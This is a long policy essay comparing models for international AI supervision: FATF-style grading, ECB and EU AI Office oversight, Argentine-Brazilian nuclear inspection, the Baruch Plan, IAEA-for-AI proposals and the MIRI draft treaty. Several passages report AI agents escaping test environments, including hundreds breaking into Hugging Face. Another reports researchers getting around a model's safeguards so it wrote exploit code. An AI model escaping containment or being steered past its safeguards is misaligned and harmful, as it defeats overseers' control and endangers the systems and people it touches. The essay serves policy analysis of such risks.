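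The import ban would be hard to apply to goods. A bank usually knows which country a payment came from, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. In the more workable version in Trager's *Foreign Affairs* essay of December 2026, members could refuse AI products and services from companies whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries. They could also withhold chips, cloud services and the most capable models. The Netherlands, for example, might refuse to ship its lithography machines, and South Korea its memory chips.

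The new body would begin as FATF did, with a statement by leaders or ministers, and Trager thinks governments could set it up within months. It would ask members to ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests, and ensure that AI systems develop their successors only under strict oversight, in a process that people can stop. Because laws are public, anyone could check whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents without visiting California.

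Leaders will agree to a founding paragraph only if they want the body. In September 2026 all G20 members backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Trager argues that the body would be worth creating even without the United States and China, since American and Chinese companies would still want customers in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr likewise want middle powers to require testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

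Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes dividing authority by subject. Binding rules would cover only loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations that also showed abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on test methods and incident reports, and decide for themselves about everything else, including data, content and industrial policy.

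Stauffacher's core would hardly affect the middle-sized state. Using every chip, the state's national data centre would need 29 days to reach 10^26 operations and most of a year to reach 10^27, and the hospital's month-long job would stay well below both. The second condition is a problem, though, because nobody can demonstrate what a model can do until a developer has at least partly trained it. The core might therefore bind a developer only after the most dangerous step.

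International banking standards also cover more banks than Stauffacher suggests. The Basel Committee has set minimum capital standards for all internationally active banks since 1988, in addition to its rules for the largest banks. Stauffacher describes governments as having agreed on standards only for banks that could endanger the whole system, leaving the rest of banking to each country. Banking therefore offers weak support for the idea that international supervision will stay limited to a narrow core.

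### What a government gives up

A state that accepts grading gives up almost nothing in law. It receives no orders and admits no devices, so it easily passes Anzilotti's test of independence. Shlomit Wagman, a former FATF evaluator, argues in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world.

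The practical harm can be much greater. Suppose evaluators find that the middle-sized state has a good AI law but only three officials to enforce it, and put the state on a grey list. Its data centre keeps running, and the hospitals notice no change. But chip sellers may avoid the whole country, as banks do, because a lost sale costs them less than a fine. The centre would need about 450 new chips a year just to replace those that fail. It could run for a long time with a few missing, but it would soon lag behind centres that could buy newer chips. The state could also suddenly lose any foreign AI service it relied on. No arbitrator would hear a complaint about this, because each supplier would have made its own commercial decision.

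Grading also reaches further into government than metering does, and Litfin's distinction between autonomy and control helps explain the difference. A state that lets inspectors count its chips loses some privacy in one building, but its parliament can still pass any AI law it likes outside the agreed limit. To get a good grade, a state has to keep its whole AI law close to a model text, pay for a regulator of the approved kind and show results. If certification also requires it to impose trade restrictions, as Trager and colleagues propose, it loses the choice of whom to trade with.

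Many of the states that FATF pressures have never had a vote in it. Its first blacklist, in June 2000, named fifteen jurisdictions, including Nauru, Niue and Liechtenstein, and none was a member. Most of the 200 jurisdictions that now accept the standards still belong only to regional bodies affiliated with FATF. Their consent is legally valid, but a small country that needs to receive payments from abroad has little choice about giving it.

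FATF's defenders can answer that it does grade its own members. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria until the country abolished anonymous savings accounts. It has since put several members on the grey list, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa, and removed all three after reforms. In 2024 it changed its procedures to concentrate on richer countries and give the poorest more time. These are improvements, but no G7 country has ever been on the grey list. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for identifying the true owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

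The better defence of grading is that it may improve on what states face without it. The United States already decides alone which countries may buy advanced chips, and it can change those decisions without publishing a standard or hearing from the countries affected. A grading body would have written criteria, draft reports that states could dispute, and a known procedure for leaving the list. A state that must import its chips could therefore gain some control, provided the list replaced unilateral export rules. If the United States kept its own rules too, the state would have to satisfy both.

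How much say the state would have depends on the voting rules, and the proposals differ widely. Trager wants permanent seats for the United States and China in a core group that decides by consensus, without exempting either from the standards, according to Actualno.com's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the essay. SCSP, an American policy group, proposes giving states together twice as many votes as companies and other non-state members. Each state's votes would be proportional to the number of leading AI companies it hosts, so a country with ten would have ten times the votes of a country with one. Stauffacher would leave regular reviews of the threshold to the UN's scientific panel on AI. That would suit the middle-sized state best, because no national vote would depend on having an AI industry.

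### Laws that exist only on paper

The text of a law is the easiest thing to grade, so governments have an incentive to pass one and do little more. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but found much weaker results when it graded whether the laws worked. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) warns that criminals can use AI to search for the countries where enforcement is weakest. A company that wanted to avoid safety tests could similarly look for a certified country that has a good law but doesn't enforce it.

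For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted untraceable companies and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that sell them in over 180 countries. International standards required the firms to ask for proper identification, but nearly half of the replies did not ask for it. Firms in tax havens, which had been under the most pressure from the lists, followed the rules more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries. The lists had apparently changed behaviour where they applied, and the countries that ran them had been more lenient with themselves.

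A capable regulator can fail too, if it depends on the companies it regulates. ICAO's auditors gave the United States a score above 90%, yet the US aviation authority had let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators would also be tempted to rely on company employees, because most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. After the second crash, China and then most other countries grounded the plane before the United States did. Grading has the advantage of leaving every government free to refuse a product that its maker's own government has approved.

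To address weak enforcement, Trager proposes making companies that rent out computing power look for suspicious activity and report it, as banks do. If the rules were the same everywhere, no provider would lose customers by being strict. Banks report to an authority in their own country, and FATF assesses only how well that authority works. Trager suggests, however, that the AI body could itself collect data from computing providers and leading developers. The reports would then leave the country, and the state would have accepted a form of remote monitoring after all, carried out by private companies. Sending the reports to the national regulator would better protect the state's secrets, but it would mean trusting a government to pass on bad news about itself.

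### When the government itself breaks the rules

Grading can fail badly when the offender runs the country, as it did in Malaysia. In 2015 FATF published an evaluation that found Malaysia's laws satisfactory on nearly all the recommendations, and in February 2016 it made the country a full member. In the same years, people close to the prime minister, Najib Razak, were stealing billions of dollars from 1MDB, a state investment fund. Hundreds of millions went into Najib's personal accounts. He was also finance minister, so the evaluators were grading institutions that answered to him. Journalists exposed the theft, and American investigators traced the money through foreign banks. A Malaysian court convicted Najib in 2020, after voters removed him from office.

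An AI body would be just as exposed, and some designs would not cover governments' own work. Trager and colleagues leave out AI that the state builds under its direct authority for the military or intelligence services, partly because they expect agreement on it to take longer. The army in the running example could therefore train a large model on 20,000 of the national data centre's chips, reaching 10^26 operations in five months, without affecting its country's certificate. The 2026 plan has no obvious exemption of this kind. But Trager concedes, according to Actualno.com, that such a regime could not stop secret state programmes unless it also tracked chips and sent inspectors.

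Compute providers' reports would help only if the provider were independent of the user. In the middle-sized state, the government might own the data centre, set its budget and appoint its managers, who would have to report their own minister. Inspectors like those AI Frontiers describes, who work beside laboratory staff and question them, would at least have another source of information. A grading body could protect whistleblowers, but it would have no staff on site to talk to them.

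Even a well-documented breach might bring no response. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members could not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. In Trager's consensus-based body, the United States or China could block a finding against itself unless the rules excluded the vote of the country under review. The problem matters most between these two countries. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) expresses doubt that Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Certifying that China had good AI laws would not confirm compliance, because the Chinese leadership can set its own laws aside.

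A middle-sized state may find a mixture easier to accept than either model alone. Its national regulator could police companies, foreign officials could grade the regulator, and an international body could keep a register of all large groups of chips, including the army's. Trager sees a register of computing power as preparation for stricter measures. This order suits governments because it puts company data centres first. But a government can order its companies to stop, while possibly nobody else in the country can check the army's data centres.

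## What happens when states hand supervision to a common authority?

Grading leaves every decision about a company or a data centre with national regulators. In a few fields, governments have gone further and let a common authority deal directly with companies or plants. The European Union has done this for large banks and, since August 2026, for the most capable AI models. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere, and the Soviet Union refused. Current plans for an AI inspectorate or a joint AI project borrow from these cases.

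### The European Central Bank and the largest banks

Until 2014 each euro country supervised its own banks. National supervisors were often slow to admit that a big domestic bank was in trouble, partly because a rescue could ruin the government that paid for it. Spain's government was close to ruin in June 2012. Investors expected it to borrow heavily to save the banks, so they charged it more for loans. This hurt the banks further because they held so much government debt.

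On 29 June 2012 the euro countries' leaders agreed that their joint rescue fund could put money directly into troubled banks, but only once a single European supervisor was in place. Germany and the other likely payers did not want to rescue banks that someone else had supervised badly. The EU's treaties already allowed governments to give the European Central Bank (ECB) supervisory tasks by a unanimous vote, so no country had to ratify a new treaty. Before the ECB took over supervision in November 2014, it and the national supervisors examined 130 banks and found 25 of them short of capital, by a total of €25 billion.

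The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises about 110 banking groups, which hold more than 80% of the euro area's banking assets. Its teams include officials from the national supervisors, and the team leader normally comes from a different country than the bank. National supervisors oversee the smaller banks, but the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them. It can search a bank's premises, make the bank raise capital, remove managers, impose fines and withdraw a licence.

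Each country's supervisor has one vote on the ECB's supervisory board, which prepares decisions about banks. A majority is usually enough, so a country can lose a vote on its own bank. In June 2017 the ECB judged that Banco Popular, one of Spain's largest banks, was failing. A separate EU body, the Single Resolution Board, sold it overnight to a competitor for one euro, and Spain's national rescue fund carried out the sale. Many shareholders challenged the sale in the EU's courts.

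Countries outside the euro could choose whether to join ECB supervision. Bulgaria and Croatia joined in 2020, while Sweden and Denmark stayed out. A euro country cannot leave ECB supervision without leaving the euro. The prospect of the rescue fund putting money directly into banks attracted Spain in 2012, but the fund has never done so. A state that gives up a power in return for future help should settle the terms of that help first.

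### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, power over any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 and had to rely on voluntary cooperation before then. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not given it access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Only Britain's AI Security Institute, which is outside the EU, had tested Mythos directly.

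The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the Commission's present powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*. The Commission can demand documents and information from a company. If those are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of an EU-wide risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission can then ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies that refuse face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

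An evaluation of this kind would be remote supervision in nearly the full sense. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Evaluators may get access to source code, model weights and the machines that host the model, including every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the company from learning the test questions, but it also prevents the company from checking what the evaluators looked at or took, which Daley wants inspected states to be able to do.

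The company also gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine, can see the documents behind them, and can appeal to the EU's courts. But if the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening a case.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 widened the role of the EU's AI Office, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office now has sole authority over most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The amended *Article 75* leaves national authorities in charge of some uses, such as AI for police and courts. National regulators must help the Office with its inspections. The Office must notify a country's regulator before taking a product off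 that country's market, but the regulator has no veto. The same amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers, requesting information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned the safety and outside testing of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from their test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running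 on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the European Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

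The companies may argue that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this, the Commission could act after an escape but would have little say over the training and testing that came before it. An ECB-style supervisor has more control from the start, because no bank can open without a licence.

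The AI Office has far fewer experts than its powers require. Christoph cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The ECB initially recruited about a thousand people for banking supervision. The Commission is building its own secure environments to test models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to let the Office check companies' claims about matters such as compute use, because the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

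If the middle-sized state in the running example belonged to the EU, the European Commission would supervise any company that trained a general-purpose model in the national data centre. The AI Act presumes that a model poses wider risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which the data centre could reach in about three days. The hospital's job would probably fall outside these rules, because the Commission's guidelines treat someone who adapts a model as its provider only if the adaptation takes more than about a third of the original training compute. The army's work would also be exempt, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Verfassungsblog explains.

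An EU government therefore cannot shield its own companies from the Commission, but it keeps control of its most sensitive computing. The Commission has no authority over the American government under the Act. The Act applies to American companies because they want to sell in Europe, so a company that gave up the European market could largely escape it.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s neither Argentina nor Brazil belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered discriminatory. Each was developing uranium enrichment in plants that international inspectors could not enter. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil made the same announcement in September 1987.

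Argentina and Brazil had cooperated for years before they inspected each other's nuclear facilities. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and in 1980 they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, wanted more control over their own armed forces' nuclear work. Alfonsín showed Sarney the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Sarney showed him a Brazilian one in 1988.

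In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded a joint agency, known as ABACC, in Rio de Janeiro. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear institutions and join the agency for particular missions, so they understand the technology without needing a permanent international career. Two Argentines and two Brazilians make up the commission that runs the agency, so neither country can outvote the other.

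If the inspectors find a discrepancy, the commission asks the government concerned to correct it. A serious breach allows the other government to suspend or end the agreement and inform the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The agency cannot punish anyone. In December 1991 the two countries also signed an agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors work alongside ABACC's but reach their own conclusions. This helps reassure other countries, which might otherwise suspect the neighbours of covering for each other.

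Brazil kept some equipment hidden even under mutual inspection. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect their design, and the IAEA objected. A compromise let inspectors see more of the pipes and connections around the centrifuges, but not the machines themselves. Inspectors could accept this because they can check enrichment by measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out.

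### The 1946 plans

After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to propose a system for international control of atomic energy. Acheson appointed a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, contributed many of the panel's ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 concluded that inspection alone would fail.

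The consultants argued that as long as states and companies could lawfully own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess whether the operators intended to misuse them. They also doubted that a purely policing job would attract good scientists. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, while states kept safer activities such as small research reactors. Anyone else who mined uranium or built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that a government that seized those on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

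Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, added swift penalties for violators and proposed that the permanent members of the Security Council lose their right to block them. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

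Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would remain. Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk first. The Soviet government objected that the Americans would keep their bombs while others opened their territory. It also saw the Authority, in which the United States and its friends would have a majority, as interference in its economy. The Americans had an equally serious objection to Gromyko's plan, which offered almost no means of checking compliance.

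The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted regular inspection of declared plants but still rejected international ownership and the loss of the veto. It had been working on a bomb throughout and tested one in August 1949, so a better offer might also have failed. Acheson thought Baruch was wrong to emphasize the veto, because a great power caught building bombs would not submit to a vote, and the other powers would have to decide whether to fight.

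Western Europe later adopted a mild form of common ownership. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Community owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, while the companies that hold the material keep an unlimited right to use it. Commission inspectors can enter plants at any time, and the Commission can put an offending company under outside management for up to four months. It used this power in 1990 against a German fuel company that had accidentally shipped enriched uranium to the United States. The inspectors have no authority over material meant for defence, so France could join while preparing to build a bomb.

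### An IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal for AI is an agency modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that countries and companies meet them, and help poorer countries use AI. It would begin with national institutes testing models together, then compare companies' published policies with the results, and only later try remote monitoring and visits to data centres. The agency would examine companies and computing clusters directly, whereas Trager and colleagues' organisation would certify a country's regulators. Belfield sees this as a difference of degree.

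A second agreement would give the agency some leverage by barring states without certified rules on frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Belfield argues that suppliers could control chips more easily than nuclear equipment. Each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Because of this concentration, a handful of supplier countries would decide, in practice, what happened to a state that failed certification.

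Critics of earlier proposals for an IAEA for AI argued that governments did not agree on the danger, that software was too intangible to inspect, and that the IAEA had failed anyway. Belfield's reply to the second objection has held up best, because large training runs still need large and visible machinery. He also expected testing to produce evidence of the danger that would bring governments together. Such evidence has since appeared, including cases of escaped agents, but it has not brought them together. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the United States and Britain renamed their safety institutes and that the 2025 summit replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. As for the IAEA's record, the agency was good at discovering that North Korea and Iran had broken their agreements but could not make either country return to compliance.

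### An inspectorate that needs no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer creating a new body to giving the IAEA more work. Its organisation and dealings with industry would follow those of the chemical weapons body, and its monitoring network would follow the test-ban treaty's. The three layers of supervision would be continuous monitoring, on-site inspections and automatically triggered challenge inspections. Inspectors would also visit the most important data centres routinely and could respond to requests from member states.

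The automatic trigger avoids part of the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. Baruch wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishment, whereas this proposal would remove only their ability to block an inspection. A government could accept that change much more easily because it would remain free to resist whatever followed. Members would still have to decide in advance what counted as unusual, and each would press for a threshold that its own data centres would not cross. The proposal does not specify who would rule on a breach after the inspectors reported, or who would respond.

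Canada's government has suggested a lighter arrangement, a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. The Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, has said the new board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December 2026 Solomon said the board was urgently needed but would not say whether governments had agreed to create it (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). If it had only the same powers as the Financial Stability Board, it could warn governments about a dangerous AI model but could not stop its release.

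### A joint project to build frontier AI

Other proposals would have states build the most capable models together. Belfield imagines a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies that would train frontier models at a few heavily guarded sites. It would begin with a pilot project, absorb the remaining private projects over time, and seek agreements with adversaries only in the last phase. He expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country.

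A middle-sized state might join to gain access to work it could never do alone. Belfield cites an estimate that the largest training run of 2030 could take 2 × 10^29 operations, which would take the national data centre almost 160 years. As a partner, the state could at least help to decide what the project trained and who could use the result. Its influence would depend on whether members had votes in proportion to their funding, as in many joint ventures, or equal votes.

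People often compare a joint AI project to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. CERN members share a laboratory and publish the results, but they remain free to build accelerators at home. An AI project on those terms would not supervise anyone. It would become a supervisor only if its members also banned other frontier training, and they would need inspections to check compliance.

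The reasoning in the Acheson-Lilienthal report applies well to the joint project. If only the project could lawfully train very large models, inspectors who found a very large training run elsewhere would not need to establish its purpose. But an authority could not own every large group of chips as easily as every uranium mine, because hospitals and companies also need chips to run existing models. A workable version would probably have to give the project only the large training clusters and leave states with data centres that cannot train large models efficiently, such as the groups of 128 chips that Scher and Thiergart describe.

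Spreading the sites among countries would protect less than it did in the 1946 plan, because a government that seized a cluster with a finished model on it could use the model the same day, while one that seized an enrichment plant would still need time to make bombs. The partners could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and dividing the keys among several countries, so that no host could run the model alone. The host could then close the site but not use it, much as if it had granted a small concession on its territory to a foreign body.

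### Who judges and who can act

The table compares the arrangements by the two powers that matter most to a supervised state.

| Arrangement | Who judges | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| ECB banking supervision | The ECB, with a vote for each national supervisor | The ECB, subject to the EU's courts |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission, after consulting national representatives on evaluations | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts |
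| Argentina and Brazil | A commission with two members from each country | Each government, by suspending or ending the agreement |
| Baruch Plan | The international authority | The Security Council, without a veto |
| Belfield's AI agency | The agency | Countries that export chips, by refusing to sell |
| Inspectorate of Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Automatic triggers start an inspection, but nobody has the job of ruling on a breach | Not settled |
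| Joint AI project | The partners | Whoever holds the sites, the chips and the keys |

Only the EU has given a common authority the power both to judge compliance and to act on violations, and only over companies. ABACC can inspect its members' plants but leaves the response to each government. The Baruch Plan would have given an international authority strong powers to do both in the largest states, which no arrangement in force has done.

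### Why some states agreed

Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions need a crisis, noting that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. The euro crisis supports this view, since leaders accepted in one night a supervisor that governments had resisted for years. The other cases fit it less well, since Argentina and Brazil founded their agency without an emergency and the 1946 negotiations failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima. A crisis probably speeds up agreement between governments that already have other reasons to agree. The escapes of 2026 have led many governments to call for international oversight, but in September President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

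The successful agreements also offered every party something it could not get alone. Spain hoped for European money, and Germany hoped for stricter supervision of the banks that might need it. Argentina and Brazil each learned that the other was not building a bomb, and both found it easier to buy nuclear technology abroad. The United States and China would each mainly gain assurance that the other was also holding back. The leading country would sacrifice more because it would give up its advantage, while the other might fear that a limit would keep it behind permanently. The 1946 talks ran into the same difficulty. Such an agreement becomes plausible only if both governments come to fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other.

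Shared courts explain much of the EU's success. A government can accept losing a vote on its own bank more easily if judges it helped to appoint can overturn the decision. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Argentina and Brazil had no common court either, but they managed with equal numbers on the commission and equal access to each other's plants. This was enough because the agency had no power to punish. Rivals who share no court might therefore agree to a body that inspects both, while each keeps its own right to respond. But an evenly divided commission can deadlock just when one side suspects the other.

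Trust is hard to create by treaty. Argentina and Brazil took eleven years to move from a nuclear cooperation agreement to mutual inspection, even though they were neighbours of similar strength with no nuclear weapons and no recent war between them. The United States and China have no comparable record of cooperation on AI. They could start with visits, as Presidents Alfonsín and Sarney did, for example by letting each other's engineers test a metering device in one civilian data centre that does no sensitive work. But building trust this way would take years, and the AI models that worried both governments at the start would be long out of date by the end.

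These conditions are much easier to meet among middle-sized states. EU members already have the courts, and countries such as Canada and Japan have long cooperated with EU members. But even if such states supervised each other thoroughly, most of the world's frontier AI would remain outside the arrangement, because the United States and China have about 90% of the relevant compute. The middle-sized states could reach American and Chinese companies only as the Commission does, by setting conditions for selling in their markets.

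The United States and the Soviet Union eventually cooperated on nuclear inspection. The IAEA opened in 1957, when both already had hydrogen bombs. In 1968 they jointly sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged other countries to accept inspections and let the two sponsors keep their weapons.

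## Would weaker states bear more of the cost?

All states are equal in law, but a treaty can give them unequal duties if they agree to it. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty does so openly. It recognizes only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and every other member promises never to acquire one. By the reasoning of the *Wimbledon* judges, those other members kept their sovereignty when they made this promise. They could still have made a poor bargain, and weaker states would run the same risk under international supervision of AI.

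### The nuclear bargain

The members without nuclear weapons received two promises in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Stauffacher notes that many people in developing countries think richer states did less than they promised under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the history helps explain why. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for sales without consulting most of the buyers. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition, although India had refused to sign the treaty. India could then receive much the same trade as countries that had signed and accepted full inspection.

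The treaty still benefited its weaker members. Each gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building nuclear weapons, and few had to give up anything their economies used. An AI agreement could require weaker states to give up more, because the chips that could train a forbidden model are also used to analyse hospital scans and run companies' software.

### Who starts with what

Developing frontier AI takes energy, compute, data, talent and capital. Stauffacher finds that only a handful of actors, concentrated in the United States, China and Europe, have all five. The same countries have written most of the international rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, that belonged to none of the main initiatives on AI governance. Most of them were in the Global South. Some of those initiatives were statements by small clubs such as the G7,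 which most countries could not have joined. The UN has since opened a dialogue on AI governance to all its members, but the dialogue makes no binding rules.

In January 2025, President Joe Biden issued a rule that sorted more than 100 countries into tiers and limited how many AI chips some of them could buy without federal approval. Even close allies had no say in which tier they were in. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, just before it took effect. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes a European Commission spokesman's objection that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

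### Two states in charge

The MIRI draft treaty is unequal in a different way from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its limits on training runs would bind the United States and China as well as everyone else, but those two countries would run the regime.

They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that carries out inspections, and together they would appoint its head. They would also fund its regular budget, which would spare weaker members the expense. The Council could invite other states of its choosing to join its debates.

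| Question | Answer under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Was consent free? | In law, yes, but a state that refuses loses access to AI chips and may face sanctions and visa bans |
| How narrow is the scope? | Training runs, chips and some AI research, which the Council can widen |
| What information leaves? | Chip lists, inspection results and details of medium-sized training runs, all of which go to the United States and China |
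| Who judges? | The Council |
| Who can act? | The Council can make a state surrender chips, and any member can use force as a last resort |
| Can the state leave? | Yes, with 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable every large group of chips |

The Council could act only if both members agreed, so each could protect itself. China could block a surprise inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block a finding that it was in breach. The middle-sized state with the national data centre would have no such protection. If its hospital applied for an exemption to adapt a model with patient data, either the United States or China could veto the exemption. Training runs in the permitted middle range would need written approval on the spot from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

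The Council could also amend the treaty. Amendments would take effect once the two members agreed, whereas the IAEA cannot change a safeguards agreement without the state's consent. A state that disliked an amendment could leave only by giving up or disabling the chips in its data centre.

Under the most extreme provision, a member with credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb facilities, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues describe this as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many governments reject that reading when an attack is not imminent. States outside the treaty could also object that, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted them. Every member would have the same right to use force, but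 few could use it against a great power. The Council would review each action afterwards, but it could condemn an American strike only if the United States voted to condemn it.

Two states could order a third to surrender its hardware, but neither could receive such an order without agreeing to it. This comes close to the subordination Anzilotti described.

Scher and colleagues defend the concentration of power by arguing that a small council can act quickly and that no agreement would work without both the United States and China. They call the text illustrative, say they are not well versed in international law, and leave open which other states might join the Council. They also argue that if only those two countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. That is a good reason to apply the limits everywhere, but not to deny the other members a vote.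 Scher and colleagues model the Council on the IAEA's board, which has 35 members.

### The American order of June 2026

A supporter of the draft could answer that many states have little control left to lose. The best evidence is the American order that cut off two of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards, leading it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior American officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

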